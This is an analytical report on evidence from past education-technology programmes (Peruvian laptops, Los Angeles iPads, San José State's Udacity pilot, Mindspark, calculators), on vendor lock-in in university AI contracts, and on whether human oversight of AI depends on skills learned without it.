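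The laptops' logs help explain this. About 45% of the applications that pupils opened were standard tools such as the word processor and the browser. Games made up another 18% and music 14%. Little of the software was directly linked to maths or language lessons, and teachers had no clear instructions on which activities suited which part of the curriculum. The e-books made no measurable difference to how much pupils read, although only about a quarter of pupils in the comparison schools had more than five books at home. On average, pupils said they had read three books on the laptop.

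Cristia and colleagues found a possible gain in general cognitive skills. Pupils with laptops scored 0.11 SD higher on an index of abstract reasoning, verbal fluency and processing speed, a gap that chance alone would produce about 7% of the time. The gain did not reappear in a later survey of other schools in the same programme.

That survey was part of a much longer study, which also addresses the objection that 15 months is too short for teachers to learn to use a new tool. *Laptops in the Long-Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024) used records up to 2019 from another 531 schools that the government had randomly assigned to receive laptops early or not. It found no sign, over eight successive years of second-grade exams, that schools got better at using the laptops. With all the years pooled, it could rule out gains larger than 0.05 SD in maths and 0.03 SD in reading. Each year,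 86.9% of pupils in the schools without early laptops moved up a grade, and the share was 1 percentage point lower in the laptop schools. The later version, *Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025), reports no significant effect on whether pupils finished school or went to university.

The comparison schools also received some laptops from 2011, eventually about 0.4 per pupil, so the study may slightly understate any effect. It still rules out an improvement large enough to justify the price.

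Pupils did learn how to use the laptop. Their skill with it rose by 0.4 SD, their skill with ordinary computers rose by less than half as much, and their internet skills did not change. If a university reports that its students have become better at prompting a chatbot, that gain may also be mostly specific to the tool.

The teachers' training had even less effect. Teachers in the laptop schools were more than twice as likely to have been trained, but they were no better with computers than other teachers and used them in class for only 0.8 hours more a week.

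Internet access may have helped students in Peru more. Cueto and colleagues cite a study by Lakdawala and colleagues in which second-grade scores rose by 0.02 to 0.03 SD a year after a school got internet access, and by 0.06 to 0.11 SD after five years. Schools did not get access at random, so this evidence is weaker, but it suggests that some benefits take years to appear.

### iPads in Los Angeles

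The Los Angeles school district planned to give each of its 640,000 students an iPad. *Learn From LA Unified* (Wan, 2015) puts the cost of the plan at $1.3 billion. The district began in 2013 with 47 schools, at a cost of $50 million. Each iPad came with a digital maths and English curriculum that the publisher Pearson was still developing. The district paid with public bonds, which could fund devices but not teacher training. Apple and Pearson provided two or three days of training at the start of the school year.

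Margolin, Haynes and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation of the Common Core Technology Project*, measured use in several ways, which gave very different impressions:

- In a 30-day period in May and June 2014, 82% of students' iPads connected to the district's network.
- When observers visited classrooms that May, they saw iPads in use in 48% of those in the programme's schools.
- Only one teacher in the 245 classrooms they visited was using the Pearson curriculum, according to Education Week's *Classroom Technology News in Brief* (2014).

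The last figure is a little unfair because it includes 53 classrooms in schools outside the programme, but leaving them out still gives only one in 192. A university that reports how many accounts were active last month is using a measure close to the first one.

Within weeks of the first iPad deliveries, students at three high schools had deleted the management software that filtered web access on 185 students' iPads. The district took back the devices at those schools and stopped students elsewhere from taking theirs home.

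In August 2014, the district stopped buying iPads under its contract with Apple. The programme continued with the devices it had and with laptops at some high schools. *Evaluation of LAUSD's Instructional Technology Initiative* (Margolin, Heppen and colleagues, 2015) found that teachers in the second year still used technology mainly to show material to the whole class, which requires only one device and a projector. Students searched the internet in 40% of the observed classrooms and did interactive work in about a third.

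These evaluations do not show whether students learned more. Margolin and colleagues had planned to examine student outcomes, but left them out of the second-year report because the programme kept changing. The Los Angeles school system had spent tens of millions of dollars on access and, two years later, still had no measure of learning, so the programme is not evidence that iPads fail to teach.

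### San José State and Udacity

San José State University belongs to the California State University system, which later bought ChatGPT Edu. In January 2013, the university announced a pilot with Udacity, a company known for free online courses with very large enrolments. Students could take remedial algebra, college algebra or introductory statistics online, for credit, at $150 a course. San José State faculty designed the courses and graded the students, while Udacity supplied the platform and mentors. San Jose State University (2013) promised supervised online exams and said the National Science Foundation would pay for an outside evaluation with public results. California State's first contract with OpenAI, for a far larger programme, did not require supervised exams, an outside evaluation or public results.

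The evaluation, Firmin, Schiorring and colleagues (2013), in *SJSU+ Augmented Online Learning Environment Pilot Project*, compared pass rates in the first term with those in ordinary classes. These are the figures for students already enrolled at San José State:

| Course | Passed online with Udacity, spring 2013 | Passed in ordinary classes |
|---|---|---|
| Remedial algebra | 30% | 34% to 54%, students repeating the course in 2004–2009 |
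| College algebra | 50% | 76%, spring 2013 |
| Statistics | 54% | 75%, spring 2013 |

Students were not randomly assigned to the two formats, and the groups were small. The 50% in college algebra is 8 of 16 students. All the San José State students in remedial algebra had already failed it once, so the table compares them with other repeaters. The pilot also included people from outside the university, among them 60 pupils from a high school that served mostly poor families. Only a third of the final sample passed.

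The Los Angeles Times' *San Jose State will suspend online courses offered with Udacity* (2013) reported that the partners suspended the programme in July 2013, when a second round of courses was already under way. In that summer round, 83% of students passed statistics, up from 50.5% in the first round, and 72.6% passed college algebra, up from 25.4%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pass rates up for online classes at San Jose State* (2013).

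Much of this improvement may have come from a change in who took the courses and who stayed. e-Literate, an education technology blog, pointed out that the summer students were a different population. Campus Technology's *SJSU MOOC Study Reveals Achievement Gains but Low Retention Rates* (2013) reports that 60% of the summer students stayed to the end, down from 83% in spring, partly because the university had made it easier to drop out. If the pass rates count only those who stayed, and the statistics course lost students at the average rate, then about 50% of those who started it in summer passed, compared with 42% in spring. The improvement would then be about 8 percentage points rather than 32.

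Online teaching itself does not seem to have been the problem. Laraway, Bathurst and colleagues compared Udacity's statistics and psychology courses with ordinary classes and with online courses the university had redesigned. The redesigned courses had pass rates similar to those of ordinary classes, while the first Udacity courses did worse than both.

Effort predicted success better than anything else Firmin and colleagues examined, including age, subject and use of support services. Of the students who submitted at least the median number of problem sets, 56% passed, compared with 10% of the rest. Hard-working students would probably have done better in any format, so the gap doesn't show whether doing more problems would have helped the others. Some students did not know that the course offered online help.

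The evaluators needed several months to obtain Udacity's usage records in a form they could analyse, and ethics approval delayed their first survey until the fifth week. Their findings therefore came too late to help the students in the first round.

### Mindspark and practice at the right level

Mindspark, practice software from the Indian company Educational Initiatives, has a much better record. It gives each pupil a diagnostic test, sets exercises at the pupil's level, and adjusts them as the pupil answers.

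*Disrupting Education?*, a summary from J-PAL, a research centre that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, describes the first experiment. The researchers recruited 619 pupils in Delhi and offered about half of them free places at after-school Mindspark centres. After four and a half months, pupils offered a place scored 0.37 standard deviations (SD) higher in maths and 0.23 SD higher in Hindi than those who were not. Only 58% of the pupils offered a place attended. If the offer had no effect on those who didn't attend, attending raised maths scores by about 0.64 SD, a very large gain.

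But pupils at the centres also got small-group teaching, which took up half of each 90-minute session. The sessions ran six days a week on top of normal school, so the extra hours and the teaching may account for a good part of the gain.

A second trial dealt with this problem by putting Mindspark into the school day. In *Adapting for scale*, Muralidharan and Singh (2025) randomly assigned Mindspark labs to 40 of 80 government schools in Rajasthan. Each class spent six periods a week in the lab in place of ordinary lessons. After 18 months, pupils in those schools scored 0.22 SD higher in maths and 0.20 SD higher in Hindi than pupils in the other schools, on tests the researchers designed without Mindspark questions. Pupils in the other schools gained 0.47 SD in maths over the same period, so Mindspark increased the maths gain by almost half without adding school time.

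Scores on the schools' own exams did not improve. The average eighth-grader in Rajasthan was working at about a fourth-grade level in maths, and Mindspark set exercises at that level. A pupil who moves from fourth-grade to fifth-grade maths has learned a good deal, but will still get most of an eighth-grade exam wrong. The school exams were too hard to show this kind of progress, just as an exam that is too easy would not show a loss among strong university students.

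### Why Mindspark worked where laptops did not

In Peru, the government provided a device and left teachers and pupils to work out what to do with it. In Rajasthan, pupils had scheduled times to use the software, their regular teacher was supposed to come with them, and each school had a paid assistant to keep the computers running and help pupils log in. The software chose the exercises, and pupils had to answer them. The trial tested all these features together, so it cannot show which mattered most.

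In the third year, to save money, the programme had each assistant cover three or four schools instead of one. Pupils then spent less time on Mindspark and gained less, but the relationship between time and gains stayed about the same. Muralidharan and Singh conclude that the assistant's regular presence may have kept pupils working. J-PAL's *Scaling Personalized Adaptive Learning (PAL) for Math and Language in India* reports that use recovered after the people running the programme saw the drop in the data and worked with schools to fix it. The assistant's presence is a plausible explanation, although the third-year estimates do not come from a randomised comparison and pupils who spend longer on the software may simply be keener.

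Muralidharan and Singh recommend tracking students' time on the platform as a cheap way to monitor such programmes. This works for Mindspark because students spend most of their time on it answering questions. It would not work for a general-purpose chatbot, because students could spend an hour answering practice questions or getting the chatbot to write an essay.

Software that replaces lessons can also do harm. De Barros (2023) studied a programme in 240 government schools in the Indian state of Haryana that mixed technology with ordinary teaching. After 11 months, maths scores were 0.15 SD lower than in comparison schools. The schools carried out the programme as planned, but teaching and pupils' attitudes got worse. De Barros thinks the difficulty of adjusting to a new way of teaching may explain the result.

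de Barros (2021) found that extra computer practice made no difference to the average pupil in a group of Indian private schools, although those with low initial scores gained 0.14 SD. This fits the idea that Mindspark helped because so many pupils in Rajasthan were far behind their lessons. Most university students are closer to the level of their courses, so they probably have less to gain from software of this kind. The exceptions may be students in remedial courses, whom San José State was trying to reach.

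The Cato Institute's brief on the Peruvian study, *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru*, similarly attributes many of the gains from technology in developing countries to structured programmes, such as after-school sessions with guided learning and extra teaching time. Researchers know much less about how to fit technology into ordinary lessons. A campus-wide AI agreement is even less structured, because it usually leaves each lecturer to decide whether to include the product in a course.

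### Calculators and dependence

None of these programmes tested whether people lose a skill when a tool does the work for them. For students, the calculator is the best-studied precedent.

Ellington pooled 53 studies in *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (2000) and published an updated analysis of 54 studies in 2003. Pupils' computation and problem-solving improved when they used calculators in both lessons and tests. When the tests did not allow calculators, the results were mixed, but calculator use did not hold back pupils' mathematical skills.

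An earlier meta-analysis, whose methods Ellington followed, examined pencil-and-paper skills across 79 research reports. Pupils who used calculators alongside traditional teaching improved their basic skills in every grade except the fourth, where sustained use seemed to harm those skills.

Many American schools teach long multiplication and division around fourth grade, when pupils are nine or ten. Calculators may do the most harm when they replace practice in a skill that pupils are still learning. The Turkish experiment, in which pupils who practised new maths with a plain chatbot did worse in the exam, fits this explanation. If this is right, introductory university courses are the riskiest place for students to delegate work to AI. But the calculator research covered many grades, and one bad result among them could be due to chance.

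The calculator studies imply more clearly that skill with a tool and skill without it need separate tests. Suppose a class averages 60 on an arithmetic test, then spends a year using calculators and averages 80 with them and 58 without. Neither later score measures both skills. England's GCSE mathematics exam, which most pupils take at 16, tests both by barring calculators from one paper and allowing them in the other two. A university that wants its graduates to work well with AI and reason without it needs both kinds of test.

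### How far the comparison with chatbots holds

Research gives some support to defenders of AI in education, who often point out that arithmetic survived the calculator despite an earlier generation's worries. But a calculator takes over only one step of a problem. A pupil with a word problem still has to work out what the question means, decide which numbers to multiply and notice if the answer is absurd. A chatbot can do all of that and write out the reasoning too. The pupils in the earlier meta-analysis also had traditional teaching, so its reassuring result applies to calculators added to ordinary practice, which a student who delegates every assignment no longer gets.

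A laptop without internet access is an even worse comparison, because it can neither do the homework nor explain it. The tools differ in three ways that matter for learning:

| Tool | Can it do the graded work? | Does it teach at the student's level? | Who decides how students use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peruvian laptop | No | No | Teachers and pupils |
| Calculator | Only the calculations | No | Mostly the teacher, in class |
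| Mindspark | No, it sets the exercises | Yes, after a diagnostic test | The timetable and the software |
| General-purpose chatbot | Most written work | Yes, if the student asks | Mostly the student |

A chatbot could therefore do more good than the laptops did, because it can explain almost any topic and produce as many practice questions as a student wants, but it could also do more harm. Pupils in Peru rarely used their laptops for anything that would raise their scores, so the null result there is no reason to expect the same from a tool that students use for graded work every week.

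The unused accounts at California State show that access to chatbots doesn't guarantee use either. But California State's students already had free chatbots, whereas a Peruvian village had hardly any computers before the laptop programme. An agreement may therefore change AI use far less than the laptops changed computer use, even if each hour of AI use matters more.

The lesson about design and supervision applies best to campus AI. It is consistent with the 19-university trial, in which AI activities that instructors built for their own courses raised exam scores. But supervision in Rajasthan meant an adult in the room during a fixed lesson. A university can arrange that for a tutorial or a computer lab, but not for a student writing an essay at midnight, when delegating the work to AI is most tempting.

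These programmes offer only weak support for the common claim that the novelty of new technology fades. In Los Angeles, several schools had put their iPads away by late spring of the first year, but the overall share of active devices stayed fairly steady. In Rajasthan, the gain in maths grew from 0.15 SD in the first few months to 0.22 SD after 18 months, and use fell only when the programme cut its staff. Students may well lose enthusiasm for a chatbot that quizzes them and makes them work, but there is little reason to expect them to tire of one that finishes an assignment in two minutes, because it saves just as much time in the third year as in the first.

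## How institutions become locked in to a vendor

A university that finds its AI agreement is weakening students' reasoning can ask for a different product, change vendors or cancel. Vendor lock-in makes all of these more expensive. It builds up gradually, mostly through decisions that are sensible on their own:

1. The vendor offers a low opening price, and the university signs before it knows how people will use the product.
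2. The university trains staff on that product and writes guides to it.
3. Lecturers design assignments around its features and build custom assistants, which are versions of the chatbot loaded with a course's instructions and readings.
4. Students and staff accumulate conversations they may want to look up again.
5. The IT department connects the chatbot to the learning platform, the website where courses keep their materials, assignments and grades.
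6. The contract comes up for renewal, and the university has to count what it would lose by leaving as well as compare prices.

California State's published criteria for choosing a vendor include continuity for existing users, which favours its current vendor. But several of these steps had made little progress there by the renewal in May 2026. Few faculty had completed the AI training, and most people had never signed in.

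### Data, habits and course design

Data lock-in occurs when people can't easily move their files, conversations or settings to another product. The University of Illinois' Gies College of Business had this problem when it moved from ChatGPT Team to ChatGPT Edu, even though OpenAI makes both. The college's *Illinois ChatGPT EDU Setup* (2025) tells staff to copy each custom assistant's name, description and instructions into a document, note its settings, and rebuild it by hand in the new account. OpenAI had also removed the option to export chat history from Team accounts.

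Copying an assistant might take 20 minutes, but testing it on a rival's model could take much longer because the same instructions can produce different behaviour. A tutor that reliably withholds answers on one model may give them away on another, and if the lecturer doesn't check, students could end up using it for delegating instead of tutoring.

A university that changes vendors cannot export habits and course design to the new product. Lecturers know what the old product does well and have written handouts for it. Most of the ChatGPT users in California State's survey were on the free version, so students' habits mostly formed outside the agreement. ChatGPT therefore has an advantage over its rivals even at a university that has never paid for it.

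Dependence on AI is a separate problem from dependence on one vendor. A lecturer whose homework assumes that every student has a chatbot could replace ChatGPT with Gemini fairly quickly, but going back to homework without AI would mean rewriting the course. Students who delegate their essays can use any chatbot. A university might therefore leave OpenAI easily but still struggle to restore its students' independent reasoning.

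### How much a switching cost lets a vendor charge

Suppose the current vendor charges *p* dollars per person per year and a rival offers an equally good product for *r*. Moving costs *s* per person, once, and the new contract lasts *T* years. A university that looks only at money stays if

*p × T ≤ r × T + s*, which is the same as *p − r ≤ s / T*

So the current vendor can charge more than its rival by up to the switching cost spread over the contract.

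California State has about 533,000 students and staff. If switching cost $15 for each of them, the total would be about $8 million, and over a three-year contract OpenAI could charge about $5 more per person per year than a rival. The renewal costs about $24 per person, so a rival would have to offer the same service for about $19 to win. The $15 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

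| Switching cost per person | Total | Possible premium per person per year | Share of the $24 price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $2.7 million | $1.67 | about 7% |
| $15 | $8 million | $5 | about 20% |
| $45 | $24 million | $15 | about 60% |

Most of the cost would be people's time, which isn't invoiced. If 61,000 employees each spent two hours learning a new product and adapting their materials, at $60 an hour, that time alone would cost $7.3 million. But moving people who have never signed in costs almost nothing. With 47% of accounts activated, an average of $15 across all accounts means about $32 per activated account, which may be too high.

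The formula also helps explain low opening prices. A vendor that expects to collect an extra $8 million after renewal can afford to discount the first contract by nearly that much to win the customer. If several vendors compete for that contract, they should offer most of the later premium as an upfront discount, so the university loses little money overall. California State didn't invite competing bids for its first contract, so it had less assurance of such a discount.

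Only the *extra* cost of leaving counts in the formula, because staying has costs too. OpenAI plans to retire custom GPTs, its name for custom assistants, on December 11, 2026, and replace them with plugins. Sharing settings, existing conversations and links to outside services don't transfer automatically, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Discontinuing Custom GPTs and Moving to Plugin Architecture* (2026). Customers with an approved deferral have until February 11, 2027, according to OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces*. A lecturer who has to retest an assistant anyway takes on less extra work by rebuilding it on a rival's product, so a forced change like this is a good time for a university to invite bids.

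### Google ends free storage

In 2021, Google announced that it would end unlimited free storage for universities and limit each institution to 100 free terabytes. It said storage use was growing fast and unevenly. Boston University was storing 6.5 petabytes, 65 times the new allowance, according to the university's *University negotiates discount for new Google Workspace charges*. North Carolina State University had about 5.5 petabytes, according to its student newspaper, Technician.

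Boston University negotiated a discount on the new charges, while its student government condemned Google for trying to "price gouge students". North Carolina State looked for ways to store less. Stanford planned a strict limit but adopted a much more generous one of 5 terabytes after hearing people's concerns, according to its *University Sets 5 TB Google Workspace Limit*.

UC San Diego also introduced limits. It signed a seven-year agreement for the top-tier edition of Google's software, and its *Google Workspace Transition* gives the campus's "extensive use" of that software as the reason. This is the clearest sign of lock-in among these cases, because existing use drove the purchase. It doesn't prove that Google overcharged, since storing petabytes costs money and UC San Diego considered its terms favourable.

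Chatbot conversations take up little storage space. If each of California State's 533,000 people kept 500 conversations of 2,000 words, the text would come to about 3 terabytes. Boston University had about 2,000 times as much in Google's storage. Uploaded files and images would add to the total, but the amount of data alone is unlikely to stop a university from leaving a chatbot vendor.

### Leaving a learning platform

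Learning platforms are harder to leave because nearly every course runs through them. One of them, Canvas, serves over 41% of colleges and universities in North America, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Hackers broke into it on April 30, 2026, and a week later, during final exams, they posted a ransom demand of roughly $10 million on its login page. *Between a Breach and a Hard Place* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reports that 8,809 schools and universities were affected. Students and faculty lost access to exams, assignments and grades, and campuses improvised (Salon, 2026).

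An attack like this gives customers a strong reason to leave, but it doesn't make leaving any cheaper. Higher Education Executive Intelligence's *Canvas*, a market newsletter, estimates that a mid-sized university would spend $500,000 to $2 million on a move and run both platforms for 18 to 36 months. The newsletter also reports that most institutions stayed with Blackbaud, whose software many universities use for fundraising, after its 2020 breach.

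The City University of New York (CUNY) left its platform, Blackboard, for a rival, Brightspace. The new contract was approved in June 2023, and CUNY planned a transition of two and a half years, with each college joining one of four groups and preparing for at least a semester. CUNY's *Blackboard availability ends December 18, 2025* (2025) reports over 239,000 students, 18,000 faculty and 33,000 courses on the new platform. So a very large university can switch, but slowly. If a university needed two and a half years to act on evidence that a product was harming students' reasoning, many of the students studied would have graduated by then.

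*The Thing That Should Not Be*, on the blog opensorcery, roughly estimates that the State University of New York has used four learning platforms in 20 years, and that $37 million of the $50 million it spent went on ones it later dropped. The platforms worked while the university had them, so that money wasn't all wasted. The repeated moves suggest that lock-in delays switching platforms more than it prevents it.

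A campus chatbot usually holds no official grades and has far fewer links to other systems, so it should be much easier to replace. The difference will shrink if universities let it submit assignments, plan degrees and read student records.

### When the vendor fails

The Los Angeles school district had the opposite problem from lock-in when its vendor collapsed. In March 2024 the district unveiled "Ed", a chatbot for students built by the start-up AllHere. Education Week (2024) gives the price as up to $6 million over five years. According to Fortune (2026), the district ended its dealings with AllHere about three months later, after paying $3 million, and the company went bankrupt. Federal prosecutors charged AllHere's founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with defrauding investors. *Founder of company that created LAUSD chatbot charged with fraud* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) reported that the district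 had switched the chatbot off but still hoped to salvage it.

The FBI later opened an investigation into the project. The district's superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, resigned in June 2026; he denies wrongdoing and has not been charged, according to Talk 650 KSTE's *Carvalho Resigns As L.A. Schools Superintendent* (2026).

Supplier failure and lock-in require partly different precautions. A five-year contract can protect a customer from price rises, but it offers little protection if the vendor runs out of money. Paying in stages as the vendor delivers a working product limits that loss. Keeping copies of course materials and assistant instructions outside the product helps in both cases because it makes switching easier, and a customer whose vendor collapses has to switch immediately.

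A long contract can also leave an institution with an outdated product when the technology changes quickly. The Markup's *California colleges spend millions on faulty AI systems* (2026) found that the Los Angeles Community College District, which is separate from the school district, had approved about $3.8 million in chatbot contracts running through 2029. The chatbot at one of its colleges couldn't correctly name the college's president. Some of these older products rely on answers that staff maintain by hand. Officials say the chatbots still handle thousands of conversations a month and save students trips to campus, but a district choosing today could buy something much better.

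The University of Colorado's agreement is easier to leave. In CU Boulder's *Provost Ann Stevens answers questions on CU system-ChatGPT agreement* (2026), the provost acknowledges that lock-in is a real concern and says that concern is partly why the agreement has a time limit and leaves room for other tools.

### How easily universities could change chatbots

Lock-in is likely to be weaker with chatbots than with earlier products, because general-purpose chatbots are close substitutes and a student can paste the same question into any of them. Prices have also fallen at renewal. California State now pays $1.60 per seat per month, or about $19 a year, and says its closest alternative would have cost $8 a month. The cost per person is higher, at about $24 a year, because the university bought more seats than it has students and staff. A vendor exploiting lock-in would charge more than its rivals,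 so California State's price shows no sign of such exploitation.

The price per seat may not be all a university pays, though. The University of Connecticut bought ChatGPT Edu seats for faculty and staff at a set price that covered both basic and advanced models. About a year later, OpenAI told the university that it would charge for usage on top of a subscription from July 2026. UConn's *Upcoming Changes to ChatGPT Edu Subscriptions* (2026) says the university was still working out how to budget for this. UC Davis' lower seat price also came with usage limits. Heavy users could cost a university more even as the price of a seat falls, and they would also find it hardest to leave the vendor.

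A university can also weaken its own bargaining position by announcing a deal before finalising it, because walking away is harder after promising the deal to hundreds of thousands of people. The University of California announced its new OpenAI deal in November 2026, before it had finalised the purchasing amendment, according to The Santa Barbara Independent's *Why California’s Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* (2026).

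Several universities already use more than one vendor. UC Davis offers ChatGPT Edu alongside Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and its own Rocky AI Chat. Dartmouth hosts some models locally and licenses others from companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Oxford Law Blogs. People who have two chatbots can lose one without much disruption.

Dropping a vendor would still cost these universities money. Lecturers would have to retest custom assistants and revise their materials, and IT departments would have to rebuild any links to other systems. A replacement might also need a security review, such as the one Oxford carried out on ChatGPT Edu. There seems to be no published account of a large university moving everyone from one chatbot vendor to another, so the total cost is unknown. The total is probably well under $15 a person at a university whose students mostly ask a general-purpose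 chatbot ordinary questions.

### Several models behind one campus interface

A university can reduce its dependence on any one vendor by building its own interface. Students see one campus website, and software behind it, called a gateway, sends each request to whichever model the university has chosen. Yale's Clarity platform works roughly this way, with one Yale-branded interface for several models. UC San Diego's gateway also connects to models the university runs itself, according to Campus Technology's *Supporting Citizen Developers and AI Innovation at UC San Diego* (2026).

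If a model gets worse or more expensive, the university can replace it without asking everyone to learn a new website. The university also controls the assistants' instructions, so it could make a tutoring mode the default for first-year courses. But it still has to retest the assistants when it switches models, and students who dislike the tutoring mode can open a free chatbot in another tab.

Whether a gateway saves money depends on how much people use it. A university typically pays for models behind a gateway by the amount of text they process, so unused accounts cost almost nothing. California State pays about $52 a year for each activated account. A gateway would be cheaper only if models, software and staff together cost less than that per active user, or about $1 a week. Light users would probably cost less, but a few people running long coding or research tasks could use up the savings.

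A university that builds its own system also becomes dependent on that software and the people who maintain it. If they leave, the system may be harder to replace than a commercial one.

### Running models on university computers

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, let a university do without an outside AI vendor. In November 2026, California's public universities and colleges were discussing whether to run these models on a larger scale. The most specific request, California Community Colleges' *The Future of Learning and Generative Artificial Intelligence Budget Request*, asks the state for $9 million once and $12 million a year to give all 116 colleges access to a shared network called CENIC AIR. The money would pay for hardware, power, staff and training. The University of California was considering something similar, and California State described its talks as "initial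 conversations".

The community colleges have requested $45 million over three years, or about $7 a year for each of their 2.2 million students. California State pays about $24 per person for ChatGPT Edu. The comparison is rough because the request doesn't specify how many students could use the system at once or how good the models would be. The colleges promise a "fraction of the cost of commercial solutions" but include no calculation. Commercial contracts will also become more expensive in January 2027, when California extends its sales tax to software subscriptions.

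The request also includes a claim that faculty-vetted AI tutors cut failure rates in basic mathematics from 35% to 11%. It cites no study and describes no comparison group, so the claim is weak evidence that the new system would improve learning.

CENIC AIR may not have enough capacity. As of March 2026, it had 1,044 GPUs, the chips that run AI models, at more than 20 campuses. If 1% of community college students used it at once, about 21 students would share each GPU, not counting researchers, who also need the chips. That could be enough capacity for small models, but a large model may need several GPUs for each running copy. The $9 million would add hardware.

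Few colleges could run their own AI systems alone. In *How SDSC and CENIC Are Bringing AI Infrastructure to California's Classrooms* (Bruch, 2026), Frank Würthwein, who directs the San Diego Supercomputer Center, counts only 14 of California's more than 400 degree-granting institutions as the kind that might afford a team to do so. Under CENIC AIR, colleges own the hardware, while the supercomputer center and CENIC, a nonprofit that runs California's education network, operate it.

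Craig Hayward, who advises the community colleges on AI, told CalMatters that university-designed models are cheaper and more private but "not quite necessarily as intuitive", and that users have to write better prompts. These drawbacks matter more when competing tools are free. Only about 15% of students with access to the University of Maryland's own assistant used it. If students ignore a campus model, the university avoids lock-in but gains no influence over how they use AI.

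### What the EU Data Act requires

The EU has tried to lower switching costs by law. Its Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers "data processing services", meaning services that give customers on-demand access over a network to a shared, adjustable pool of computing resources. This includes a good deal of online software as well as rented servers. A provider must:

- let a customer begin a switch with no more than two months' notice
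- complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if a faster move is technically unfeasible
- hand over the customer's exportable data, including what the customer put in and what the service produced from it
- keep that data available for at least another 30 days
- charge nothing for the switch itself from January 12, 2027, and no more than its direct costs before then

A campus chatbot probably qualifies, since the vendor runs it on shared servers and universities reach it over the internet. The Act relaxes some duties for services built mainly to one customer's specifications, so a vendor might argue that a heavily customised product is exempt from them. The rules protect customers in the EU wherever the vendor is based. They don't help universities in California or, now that the United Kingdom has left the EU, Oxford.

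For a European university, the Act should make it easier to export conversations, uploaded files and the instructions for custom assistants. It doesn't require the vendor to hand over its model or make an assistant behave the same way elsewhere, and it allows penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early. It also doesn't change habits or course design. If moving data accounted for $2 of the assumed $15 switching cost and the Act eliminated that $2, the premium the vendor could charge over three years would fall only from $5 to $4.33 per person per year.

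## Whether overseeing AI depends on skills learned without it

Leaving a contract slowly does more damage if students are losing a skill they will later need to check AI. The evidence that people with weaker unaided skills oversee AI less well is more limited than the evidence on learning, partly because "overseeing" covers several different tasks.

Suppose a city asks an AI system whether a small cut in bus fares raised ridership. The system compares ridership before and after the cut and reports a rise of 12%. Petrol prices jumped in the same months, so many people may have switched to the bus anyway. An analyst who receives this report has to get through four steps:

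| Step | In this case | What it mostly takes |
|---|---|---|
| Know what a good answer looks like | A good study would include similar cities that kept their fares | Subject knowledge |
| Notice that something is off | The report has no comparison city, and 12% is a lot for a small cut | Subject knowledge and attention |
| Check independently | Get another city's figures and redo the estimate | Tools and data, plus enough knowledge to pick the right check |
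| Overrule | Tell the council not to rely on the 12% | Authority, time and willingness |

Procedures can help catch errors that no one has noticed. For example, an office could check every tenth report, whether or not it looks wrong. But someone still has to decide how to check them, because rerunning the AI system's own calculation would give 12% again.

An error gets corrected only if the analyst completes all the steps:

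*chance of correction = chance of noticing × chance that the check confirms it × chance of overruling*

If these chances are 50%, 80% and 90%, the analyst corrects 36% of errors. If better subject knowledge raised the chance of noticing an error to 70%, the analyst would correct about 50%. An analyst without the authority to overrule the AI would correct none.

### Bainbridge's argument about automated plants

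The classic argument that overseers need practice comes from industrial plants. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that engineers automate a process because they think human operators are unreliable, then leave operators with whatever the engineers could not automate. Operators have to watch for faults and take over when one occurs. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave several reasons why automation makes this harder:

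- Physical skills fade without use. An operator who has only been watching may overcorrect on taking over, and then struggle to tell whether the fault lies in the plant or in the correction.
- People recall knowledge less easily if they rarely use it. Knowledge of how a process behaves also develops only through use and feedback, so operators who learn it in a classroom without practical exercises will understand and remember little.
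- Operators take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal running.

In 1983, many of the operators monitoring automated plants had once run them by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators could not be expected to have. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) makes much the same argument about AI. It attributes today's productivity gains mainly to experts who developed their judgment before AI existed.

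Bainbridge's remedy was for operators to run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or practice on a simulator. The most reliable plants may need to spend the most on training, because their operators get the least practice on the job. At one automated plant Bainbridge knew of, operators on the night shift switched the process to manual unless managers were present. Universities have the opposite problem, because students working unsupervised at night may use AI when they are supposed to work without it.

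Bainbridge based the argument on earlier studies and did not test it. It also depends partly on time pressure. A plant operator may have seconds to act, while someone reading an AI-written report can usually look things up or ask a colleague. Bainbridge's operators were losing a skill they already had, but a student who delegates coursework may never acquire it. The remark about later generations fits students best, but Bainbridge had no data on them.

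### Endoscopists after routine AI use

A study of doctors provides some evidence on whether an established skill fades. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, says they compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

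The 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 procedures after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the patients in both periods were alike, about one in 17 of the later patients had an adenoma that the doctors would previously have found.

The patients were not randomised, though, so they may not have been alike, and the season or the mix of cases could have changed. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for measured differences, but they could not adjust for unmeasured ones.

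A larger Norwegian study found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. They recorded how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
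|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The changes from before to after are small enough to be due to chance, but the study doesn't rule out a real loss. Its unadjusted confidence interval includes a fall in the experienced doctors' rate from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The less experienced doctors also gained about 17 months of practice between the first and last phases, which could hide some loss.

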